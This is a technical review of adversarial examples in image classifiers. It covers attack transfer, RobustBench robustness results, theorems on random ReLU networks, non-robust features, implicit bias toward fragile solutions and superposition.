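Different models often make the same mistake on an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on examples made for a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. An RBF network matched the maxout network's wrong digit 54.3% of the time. Carlini and Wagner used transfer to test defences. They made examples for a standard network, requiring the wrong class to win by a wide margin, and these examples also fooled a distilled network.

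Adversarial examples made for standard networks transfer poorly to adversarially trained ones. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 86.0% on PGD examples made for a copy trained in the standard way. A direct attack with the same number of steps reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Testing a model only on examples made for another model can therefore greatly overstate its robustness, and the same is true of a kernel machine tested on examples made for a network.

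### Standard networks under current attacks

The RobustBench tables, which Croce and colleagues publish with their library of models, are the clearest current record of how attacks affect standard networks. In the copy of 22 May 2026, read on 4 December 2026, each table has a standard network at the bottom. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack or a stronger attack.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
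|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | standard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | adversarial | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | standard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | adversarial | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | standard | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | adversarial | 78.62% | 59.68% |

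ResNet-50 and the WideResNets are convolutional networks, and Swin-L is a large vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The adversarially trained models in the table are the best for their budget. A robust accuracy of a few per cent is low even compared with the lowest-ranked defended models, which have 41.44% on CIFAR-10 and 25.32% on ImageNet at the ℓ∞ budgets.

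The best results have improved considerably, but progress has slowed. The top CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 rose from 65.87% in late 2020 to the current 73.71%, published in 2024, and no entry in the ℓ∞ tables for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet is from after that year. Small differences between entries mean little. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 60.1% for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, which would put it first on ImageNet. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L at 58.48%.

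Large pretrained models are no less vulnerable without a defence. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions. It can classify an image "zero-shot", without training on the task, by choosing the class name that best fits it. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tested a CLIP model built on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on eight datasets. Its clean accuracy averaged 61.4% and ranged from 23.9% to 94.0%. Under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 in ℓ∞, its robust accuracy was 0.0% on all eight.

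Many multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, process images with a CLIP-type encoder. They may well inherit this weakness, but zero-shot classification doesn't measure how often they would misdescribe an altered image.

### Whether size or more data helps

Mądry and colleagues found that increasing a network's size alone made it somewhat more robust. They started with a tiny convolutional network for MNIST and repeatedly doubled its size, training each version only on clean images. Larger versions withstood one-step attacks better, especially when the perturbations were small. But one-step attacks are weak, and the far larger WideResNet-28-10 in the RobustBench tables has no measurable robustness to AutoAttack.

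Training on more data has not been enough either. CLIP's training set is hundreds of times larger than ImageNet's usual 1.3 million images, and its ViT-B/16 model still scored zero. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested larger CLIP models, up to ViT-g/14, on ImageNet at 2/255, half the usual budget, with two of AutoAttack's attacks. Only models whose image encoders had been specifically made robust withstood the image attacks. Adding random noise to the training images is an easy way to vary the data, but it hardly helps. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with every pixel's value randomly raised or lowered by ε. Its error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 was 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network.

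Scale does help with image damage that isn't designed to fool the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes results on ImageNet-C, a set of images degraded by effects such as noise, blur and fog. It covers four sizes of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder that learns from unlabelled images, all trained on the same collection. The average failure rate fell from 28.3% for the smallest to 9.6% for the largest. The effect of training data is less regular. Among CLIP models of one size (ViT-L/14), failure rates ranged from 21.7% to 28.9% depending on the training set, and the largest sets did not always give the lowest rates.

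These gains are weak evidence of robustness to attacks. The standard WideResNet-28-10 classifies 73.46% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none of the attacked ones. Corruptions are unrelated to the model's gradients, so they rarely push an image in the most harmful direction.

Larger models could still be modestly more robust than smaller ones even if both score zero. If fooling a larger model took an average change of 2/255 and fooling a smaller one took 1/255, both could score zero at 4/255. Detecting such a difference would require testing with much smaller budgets or measuring the smallest change that fools each model, as the earliest studies did.

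## Small input changes that add up

An attacker can fool a standard ImageNet network while changing pixels by only about one brightness step. These small changes have a large effect because the attacker makes more than a hundred thousand of them and chooses their directions so that they all push the output the same way. A linear classifier is enough to show how this works.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier separates two classes of CIFAR-10 images by the sign of a linear score, w · x + b, and each of its 3,072 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can add 0.0314 to every pixel value that has a positive weight and subtract 0.0314 from all the others. Each change raises the score by only 0.000314, but together they raise it by about 0.96.

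Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down. This perturbation is the same size as the first in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift in the score is √3072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. The attack therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

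For arbitrary weights, the largest shift under an ℓ∞ budget is

max w · δ = ε Σⱼ |wⱼ| = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. Random signs typically give a shift of ε‖w‖₂. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 if a single input has all the weight and √d if all the weights are equally large, so a high dimension helps the attacker only when the classifier spreads its weight over many inputs.

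The attack flips a correct answer if the score is closer to zero than ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, a linear classifier for which FGSM finds the worst perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. Their model, trained to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

But real differences between the classes also add up across pixels. Suppose the average images of the two classes differ by 0.1 at every pixel, always in the direction of the weight's sign, and the decision boundary lies halfway between them. Each average image then has a score 0.05 × 30.72 = 1.54 away from zero, so a shift of 0.96 can't change the score's sign. If the difference is only 0.04 per pixel, the distance is 0.61 and the attack succeeds. The attack succeeds whenever ε is larger than half the difference per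 pixel, regardless of the number of pixels.

High dimension makes such faint differences useful. Suppose each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A classifier that looked at one pixel with a class difference of 0.04 would be right only 54% of the time. Over 3,072 pixels, the score's standard deviation is only 0.11, so an average score of 0.61 gives almost perfect clean accuracy. The attack reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. Neighbouring pixels in real images vary together, so a real classifier gains less from adding them up.

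### Input gradients and image size

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are fragile because their components behave almost linearly, so small input changes add up. A ReLU, for example, is linear on either side of zero. In their account, designers choose such components because near-linearity makes them easy to train.

In a nonlinear network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. For small ε, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, and an ℓ2 attack raises it by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) used this approximation to study how fragility depends on image size.

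If the weights stay the same size as d grows, the shift in a linear score grows in proportion to d, as Goodfellow's team predicted. But standard initialisation makes the weights smaller when a unit has more inputs, to keep its output at the same scale. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, so ‖w‖₁ is about √d. At ε = 8/255, the attack shifts the score by about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, while the usual size of the score stays the same.

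Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds at initialisation for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. They assume that:

- the weights have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and have variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit;
- each ReLU lets through half of its inputs, independently of the weights;
- every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output.

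The derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it is off. When the derivative is squared and averaged, the cross terms between different paths average to zero. The factor of 2 in the weights' variance offsets the ReLUs that are off, so each remaining term is, up to a constant, the product of 1/(number of inputs) over the units along the path. This product is also the probability of following that path on a random walk back from the output that chooses one input at each unit. Every walk ends at a pixel, so these probabilities sum to 1 over all paths, whatever the architecture. Each of the d pixels gets an equal share of this total, so its average squared derivative is proportional to 1/d and its typical derivative is about 1/√d.

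The assumption about the ReLUs is an approximation, because the weights determine which ReLUs are on. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, and average pooling makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts. Most importantly, trained weights no longer satisfy the assumptions, so experiments are needed to show whether the growth persists after training.

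To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network for each size with the same number of parameters. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to fool. Copying pixels adds no information, and a network could have averaged the copies of each pixel and been exactly as robust as at the original size. The extra fragility therefore came from the networks, not the data. The researchers found a similar dependence on size with ImageNet photographs at several resolutions.

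These experiments allowed only very small input changes. The image-size experiment limited them to 0.08% of the pixel range, which is about a fifth of a brightness step and nearly 40 times smaller than the usual budget of 8/255. In another experiment, the average gradient norm predicted the vulnerability of CIFAR-10 networks almost exactly at a budget of 0.5%, about a sixth of the usual one. The approximation could be much worse for larger changes.

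A large loss gradient also doesn't always mean that a model is easy to fool, since rescaling the scores changes the gradient without changing any predictions. How easily a model is fooled depends on how large the gradient of the scores is compared with the lead of the correct class. The loss can even rise while the error rate falls, as the cross-entropy on Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' test images did late in training.

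Image size may not be the best measure of dimension either. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps the image size fixed and varies the number of independent directions in which the attacker may change the image. For a linear score in d dimensions, the gradient's projection onto k random directions has only about √(k/d) of the gradient's length. An ℓ2 attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions would therefore need a change about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker would.

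### Theorems on random networks

A step along a large gradient at x may not flip the answer, because the gradient could change on the way. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that an attack along the gradient succeeds on most untrained networks whose layers shrink sharply in width. Three later papers extended the result to networks of other shapes: *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021), *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021), and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022).

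All four papers consider a fully connected network with random weights and a single output f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. They measure the size of input changes in the ℓ2 norm.

| Theorem | Networks | Condition on width | Change needed, relative to ‖x‖ | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer a vanishing fraction of the previous one | 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors | many small steps |
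| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | at least about d log² d, at most about exp(d^0.24) | about 1/√d | one step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, smooth nonlinearity | less than exponential in d | about 1/√d | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | narrowest layer larger than a power of the logarithm of the widest | about 1/√d | one step |
| Montanari and Wu | fixed depth, almost any nonlinearity | all widths tend to infinity, at any rate | 1/√d times a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes | one step |

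For CIFAR-10, 1/√d is about 1.8%. The constants in the theorems depend on the depth and on the required probability of success, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The factor 1/√d is the typical size of the cosine of the angle between x and a random direction in d dimensions. A ReLU network without constant terms satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x) · x, and with random weights, its gradient points in a random direction. Therefore |f(x)| ≈ ‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x‖ / √d, which is much smaller than it could be for a gradient of that length. If the gradient stays the same on the way to the decision boundary, the distance to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, or about ‖x‖/√d.

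It remains to show that the gradient does stay nearly the same. For two layers and a smooth nonlinearity ψ, Bubeck and colleagues write the network as

f(x) = (1/√k) Σᵢ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x),

with k hidden units, random signs aᵢ, and random weight vectors wᵢ of length about 1. They scale the input to length √d, so each wᵢ · x is about 1 in size. Their argument then has three steps:

1. The output is a sum of k terms with random signs, divided by √k, so its size is about 1 however wide the network is.
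2. The gradient is (1/√k) Σᵢ aᵢ ψ′(wᵢ · x) wᵢ. It adds up vectors of length about 1 with random signs, so its length is also about 1.
3. The second derivative along a unit vector u is (1/√k) Σᵢ aᵢ ψ″(wᵢ · x)(wᵢ · u)². Each wᵢ · u is only about 1/√d, so the sum is about 1/d for a typical u. The worst u can make it larger by a factor of about √d, which still leaves only 1/√d.

The first two steps show that moving the input a constant distance r is enough to flip the sign of the output. By the third step, moving that distance changes the gradient by at most about r/√d. When the dimension d is high, the gradient hardly changes over that distance, so a single gradient step is enough to flip the sign.

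A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, but a short step moves few units across zero. When d = 3,072, a step of length 2 in a direction unrelated to the weights switches about 1% of the hidden units on or off. The hard part of the ReLU proof is controlling this switching for all directions at once. Daniely and Schacham prove a weaker result about the gradient, that it doesn't become too short near x. This guarantees progress for an attacker who keeps following the gradient, but the gradient may change direction, so their attack takes many small steps.

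Montanari and Wu need the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient at x. This direction depends on the weights, which makes the proof harder. In the two-layer case, they split each unit's weight vector wᵢ into a part along x, which determines the unit's slope at x, and a perpendicular part, which remains random once the first is known. This lets them drop the upper limits on width, which had left open whether extremely wide networks are more robust. Their result also covers the Gaussian-process limit. It might not hold after training, even in the kernel regime, where a separate proof is necessary.

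Depth needs a limit because Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers and suitable widths is, with probability at least 0.9, nearly constant over all inputs of the same length. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it is useless as a classifier. Montanari and Wu point out that a deep network that outputs both classes often enough could still have adversarial examples that are too hard to find in one step, because its output varies less smoothly.

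### From random to trained networks

These theorems describe networks before training, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. There is some evidence that small changes still fool networks after training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images to length 28, which makes the theoretical distance ‖x‖/√d equal to 1, and gradient descent fooled the networks on most of 1,000 images within a distance of a few units. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images. They suggest that networks may return to something like their initial gradients away from the training data.

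A neural network can in principle be robust, even when its inputs are high-dimensional. Suppose any two images from different classes differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel. A classifier can then give each image's label to every point within ε of it in every pixel, which makes it robust to changes of up to ε per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with enough hidden units can represent such a function, whereas a linear classifier can't keep its output constant around each training point and still tell the classes apart.

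Other theories attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data. If images were spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, most of them would lie close to the decision boundary of any classifier that gave each class a substantial share. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that natural images aren't spread out like this, since their pixels become more strongly correlated as resolution rises. Daniely and Schacham add that people recognise images without making these mistakes, so the case that most needs explaining is the one in which a robust classifier exists. For well-separated classes, a theory must explain why standard training finds a fragile classifier instead, perhaps one that relies on non-robust features.

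Random weights can't explain why adversarial changes transfer between networks. Bubeck and colleagues show that in a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, a change along one fixed direction, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, fools the network on different inputs. But for two networks with independent random weights, these directions would be almost perpendicular, so a change that fools one should have little effect on the other. The transfer between trained networks must therefore come from their training.

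The geometric account also doesn't explain why adversarial training works. Adversarially trained networks keep much of their accuracy under attack, even though they have the same input dimension as standard networks that score zero. For small budgets, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images amounts to adding a penalty of (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖ to the loss, with the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks. In their experiments with enlarged images, training on PGD examples weakened the √d growth, at first with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the penalty doesn't explain how a network can reduce its gradients so much and still classify well. It also doesn't explain why training on multi-step attacks gives better protection than training on one-step attacks, which often leaves networks open to multi-step attacks. Bubeck and colleagues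 call a theoretical explanation of this difference an open challenge.

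## Fragile features and the solutions gradient descent finds

Adversarial examples transfer between trained networks, which suggests that the networks share a weakness. One possible explanation is that the data contain highly predictive patterns that a small change to the input can reverse, and an accurate model will use them. Another is that gradient descent tends to find a fragile classifier even when a robust one fits the data just as well.

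### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It need not be anything a person would recognise. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they measure two things:

- usefulness, E[y · f(x)], which is the feature's average agreement with the label;
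- robust usefulness, E[min y · f(x + δ)], where the attacker chooses the worst δ within the budget for each input.

A feature is useful if it correlates positively with the correct label on clean data, and robust if that correlation stays positive under attack. A non-robust feature is useful on clean data, but an attacker can make the correlation negative, so that the feature indicates the wrong label.

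Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which the two kinds of feature compete. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature is ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, and the attacker may change every value by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. A classifier that uses only one of the following features then has these results:

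| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of all weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The average of the weak features is the better predictor on clean data, but the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by shifting each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy.

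No classifier can have both advantages in this problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the clean error rate is r, robust accuracy is at most r · p/(1 − p), or 19r in this example. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs that the classifier can't tell apart. After the attack, a positive example has the weak features of a negative one. If its strong feature is +1, it is indistinguishable from a clean negative example whose strong feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 95% of attacked positives but only 5% of clean negatives. A classifier that labels them all positive gains 19 times as much robust accuracy on the positives as it loses in clean accuracy on the negatives.

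Standard training minimises average loss on clean data. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for slightly larger η, a linear support vector machine with the lowest possible such loss has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. More data wouldn't help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is in the distribution itself. Minimising the loss on attacked inputs instead gives a classifier with accuracy p on both clean and attacked inputs, for any ε below 1.

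A single direction in the data can also be a non-robust feature, without any averaging of thousands of weak ones. Ilyas and colleagues also studied two Gaussian classes, for which the most accurate classifier gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. Suppose the class means are at ±2 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and at ±0.3 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best classifier has 99.98% clean accuracy, but an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 reduces this to 0.1%, because a change of 0.8 is eight standard deviations in the second direction but less than one in the first. A classifier that ignores the second direction has 97.7% clean accuracy and 88.5% under the same attack.

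It isn't clear that real images force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. People seem to be both accurate and robust, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. In RobustBench's ℓ2 table for CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network has higher clean accuracy than the standard one, though it is larger.

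### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real datasets contain useful non-robust features by building a training set in which, as far as possible, nothing else predicts the label:

1. They train a standard network on the original images.
2. For each image, they choose a target class t.
3. Within a small budget, they search for the change that most lowers the network's loss on class t.
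4. They save the changed image with the label t.

A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", although it still looks like a dog. They then train a new network on these images alone and test it on ordinary images with correct labels. In one version they choose the new label t at random. In the other, t depends on the original class, so every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
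|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, target fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. With random targets, what a person sees in the picture is unrelated to the label, so a network that relied on it would have about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed targets are a harder test, because a network that learned to label things that look like dogs as cats would get nearly every clean test image wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% therefore means the network learned a good deal from the tiny changes.

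This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, with a fixed target class for each original class. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

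*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects several responses to the experiment. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the changes might also add faint traces of robust features of the target class. Goh calculated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random targets. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some robust features leak in this way but call the effect small, although 23.5 points is over a quarter of the total. The results with fixed targets are harder to explain this way, because a faint trace of the target class would have to outweigh the much stronger visible features of the original class.

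A second objection, raised in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), is that a feature can meet the definition without being a fragile pattern in the data. One example is the sum of the strong feature from the earlier example and 20 times a pixel that contains only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This sum has a usefulness of 0.64, all of it from the strong feature. But a change of 0.06 to each value lowers the usefulness to −0.25, and nearly all of that drop comes through the noise. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such cases, but reply that their experiment rules them out as the main explanation, because a network that had learned only to use the noise would fail on clean test images.

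Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify clean images. So some adversarial examples must exploit defects of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues agree that useful non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples, but argue that networks will remain vulnerable as long as these features exist and nothing discourages networks from using them.

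They also call these features incomprehensible to humans, which may be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a study in which people guessed which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images tested, their accuracy was well above chance.

### Why gradient descent can prefer a fragile network

An overparameterised network can fit its training data in many ways. A training method's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. This bias often helps networks classify new data correctly, but Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that it can also make them fragile.

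Their proof builds on earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose gradient flow trains a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic or exponential loss and reaches a point where it classifies every training example correctly. From then on the parameters keep growing, but their direction converges to a stationary point of this problem:

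minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where w contains all the parameters. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be one. The aim is to reach a given lead on every training example with the smallest possible parameters, which is known as margin maximisation.

For a linear classifier without a constant term, small parameters also mean a large distance to the decision boundary. For a ReLU network they need not. Vardi and colleagues give an example with d training points at right angles to one another, each of length √d, half of them positive and half negative. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per training point, give every point an output of exactly +1 or −1:

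- In the robust network, unit j computes ReLU(2xⱼ · x/d − 1). This is 1 at its own point, while at any other point the input to the ReLU is −1 and the unit is off.
- In the fragile network, unit j computes ReLU(xⱼ · x/d). This is also 1 at its own point, but at any other point the input to the ReLU is exactly 0, so a tiny push can turn the unit on.

The fragile network has smaller parameters, so margin maximisation favours it. An attacker can fool it at a positive point by adding 4/√d to each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to negative points. Each negative unit then outputs only 4/d, but together they subtract 2, which changes the output from +1 to −1. The change has length 2√2 (about 2.8) for any d. The robust network withstands any change shorter than √d/2, about 28 when d = 3,072.

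The general theorem makes these assumptions:

- every training point has length √d;
- different points are nearly at right angles, and the number of points m is at most (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)), where q is the largest inner product between two points in absolute value;
- each class has at least a share c of the points.

Shifting the training examples along a single direction, the sum of all the points each multiplied by its label, then makes the network misclassify every one of them. The shift needed has length at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). By contrast, some network with at least m hidden units requires a shift proportional to √d. The fragility result holds for any width and any initial weights, provided gradient flow fits the data.

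The theorem covers only the training points, and even if these are exactly perpendicular, it allows at most 1,024 of them when d = 3,072. Experiments suggest that the limit on the number of points isn't essential. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on as many as d^1.5 random points, for d between 100 and 1,000. Changes along a single direction, much shorter than √d, still made the networks misclassify at least 92% of the training points. In a separate test with d training points, changing the networks' width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

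### Averaging over clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new test inputs and much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Points scatter around them with standard deviation σ ≤ 1. The training set contains at least k ln² d examples.

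Any two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow fits to such data has high clean accuracy, but a change of length about √(d/k), up to a constant that depends on the balance between the classes, makes it misclassify almost every test input. A robust network also exists, which a change can cause to misclassify an input only if the change is longer than √d/8. This network has one hidden unit for each cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the unit off for all other clusters.

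A linear classifier shows where √(d/k) comes from. Let its weight vector be the sum of the cluster means, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. If the means are perpendicular, the score at a cluster's mean is +1 or −1. The weight vector has length √(k/d), so the decision boundary is only √(d/k) away from the mean. Moving an input in the direction of any cluster changes this classifier's score, while the robust network's output near a given input changes only in the direction of that input's own cluster. Frei and colleagues proved that trained ReLU networks, although nonlinear, behave like the linear classifier in this respect.

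The harmful direction depends only on the cluster means and their labels, so the same perturbation fools every network that gradient flow could reach on these data. This explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which theorems about random weights do not explain.

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point would be robust on these tightly packed clusters, so the closeness of the training data does not cause the fragility. This also suggests that kernels with a short length scale may be robust, since their predictions depend mostly on nearby training points.

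The assumptions are much stricter than they look. If the means are perpendicular and d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, then σ = 1 violates the assumptions even with two clusters. Reducing σ to 1/√d, or about 0.018, allows at most nine clusters.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that when gradient descent starts from very small weights, every positive hidden unit ends up pointing towards the average of the positive cluster means, and every negative unit towards the average of the negative ones. The proof covers a finite number of training steps, but it fixes the output weights and requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰. Ignoring constants, three clusters would require about 59,000 dimensions.

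They also proved that more detailed labels can prevent the averaging. If the network learns to identify the cluster rather than only the class, each unit points towards one cluster mean, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of size proportional to √d. To test this, they split CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten. On the two-group task, the network trained on ten labels had higher accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, and the same was true for odd and even MNIST digits. But ten labels are not nearly enough for real robustness, since standard CIFAR-10 networks are trained on all ten and are still easy to fool.

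Changing the hidden units can also remove the preference for averages. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, raise the ReLU's output to a power p and rescale it. For inputs of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. Early in training, all the cluster means that activate an ordinary ReLU unit (p = 1) pull it equally strongly, so it turns towards their average. With p = 3, the pull is proportional to the square of the cosine. A mean with a cosine of 0.6 then pulls four times as hard as one with 0.3, so the unit tends to end up pointing towards a single cluster.

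Min and Vidal calculated how much this could help. If the K cluster means are perpendicular and have length 1, a perturbation of length about 1/√K can fool a classifier that uses class averages, while fooling one that uses individual clusters takes a length of about 0.71. They conjectured that training reaches these two classifiers, but proved only part of the argument, for the early phase of training on the exact cluster means. Their experiments with ten clusters agreed with the conjecture. On odd and even MNIST digits, networks with larger p withstood APGD better and had slightly higher clean accuracy, although their units did not learn individual digits.

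The same formula suggests that averaging perpendicular clusters can't by itself explain how fragile image classifiers are. With ten clusters, averaging reduces the distance to the boundary only from 0.71 to 0.32. Carlini and Wagner fooled a CIFAR-10 network with an average ℓ2 change of 0.17, which is about 1.2% of the images' typical length of about 14 after their mean is subtracted. For 1/√K to be that small, K would have to be nearly 7,000, but a 3,072-dimensional space has at most 3,072 perpendicular directions. A deep network might average features in a more complicated way, as Li and colleagues suspect, but the theorems don't cover that.

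### More features than dimensions

Some recent work instead attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so changing one feature also slightly changes the network's reading of others. Suppose 100 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.3 with the direction the network uses to detect a cat. An attacker who changes each feature by 0.05, for a combined change of length 0.5, shifts the cat reading by 1.5.

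In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of superposition in synthetic tasks and found that superposition was enough to make networks vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that it may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their account, adversarial changes to an input look like noise because they act on many features whose directions overlap with the target's but which are otherwise unrelated to it.

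The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that Stevinson and colleagues' analysis of deep networks rests on correlations between attacks and overlaps in the final layer, and doesn't test features recovered from intermediate layers. Superposition also can't be the only cause, because linear classifiers are easy to fool too, and they have no hidden layer in which to compress features.

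### Telling the explanations apart

Non-robust features and implicit bias are compatible explanations of fragility. In Frei and colleagues' clusters, the averaged direction is a useful feature that an attacker can reverse if allowed a large enough perturbation. The explanations differ on whether an equally accurate robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues' problem has none, so any accurate model must be fragile, whereas the cluster problems have one that gradient descent does not find.

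The experiment with wrong-looking labels is good evidence that fragile features generalise, but it leaves open whether robust features could have worked as well. The network used to build the new training set already gives nearly every changed image its new label, so it fits that set almost perfectly. If training is biased towards such solutions, it can lead a new network to a similar one, which will also work on clean images.

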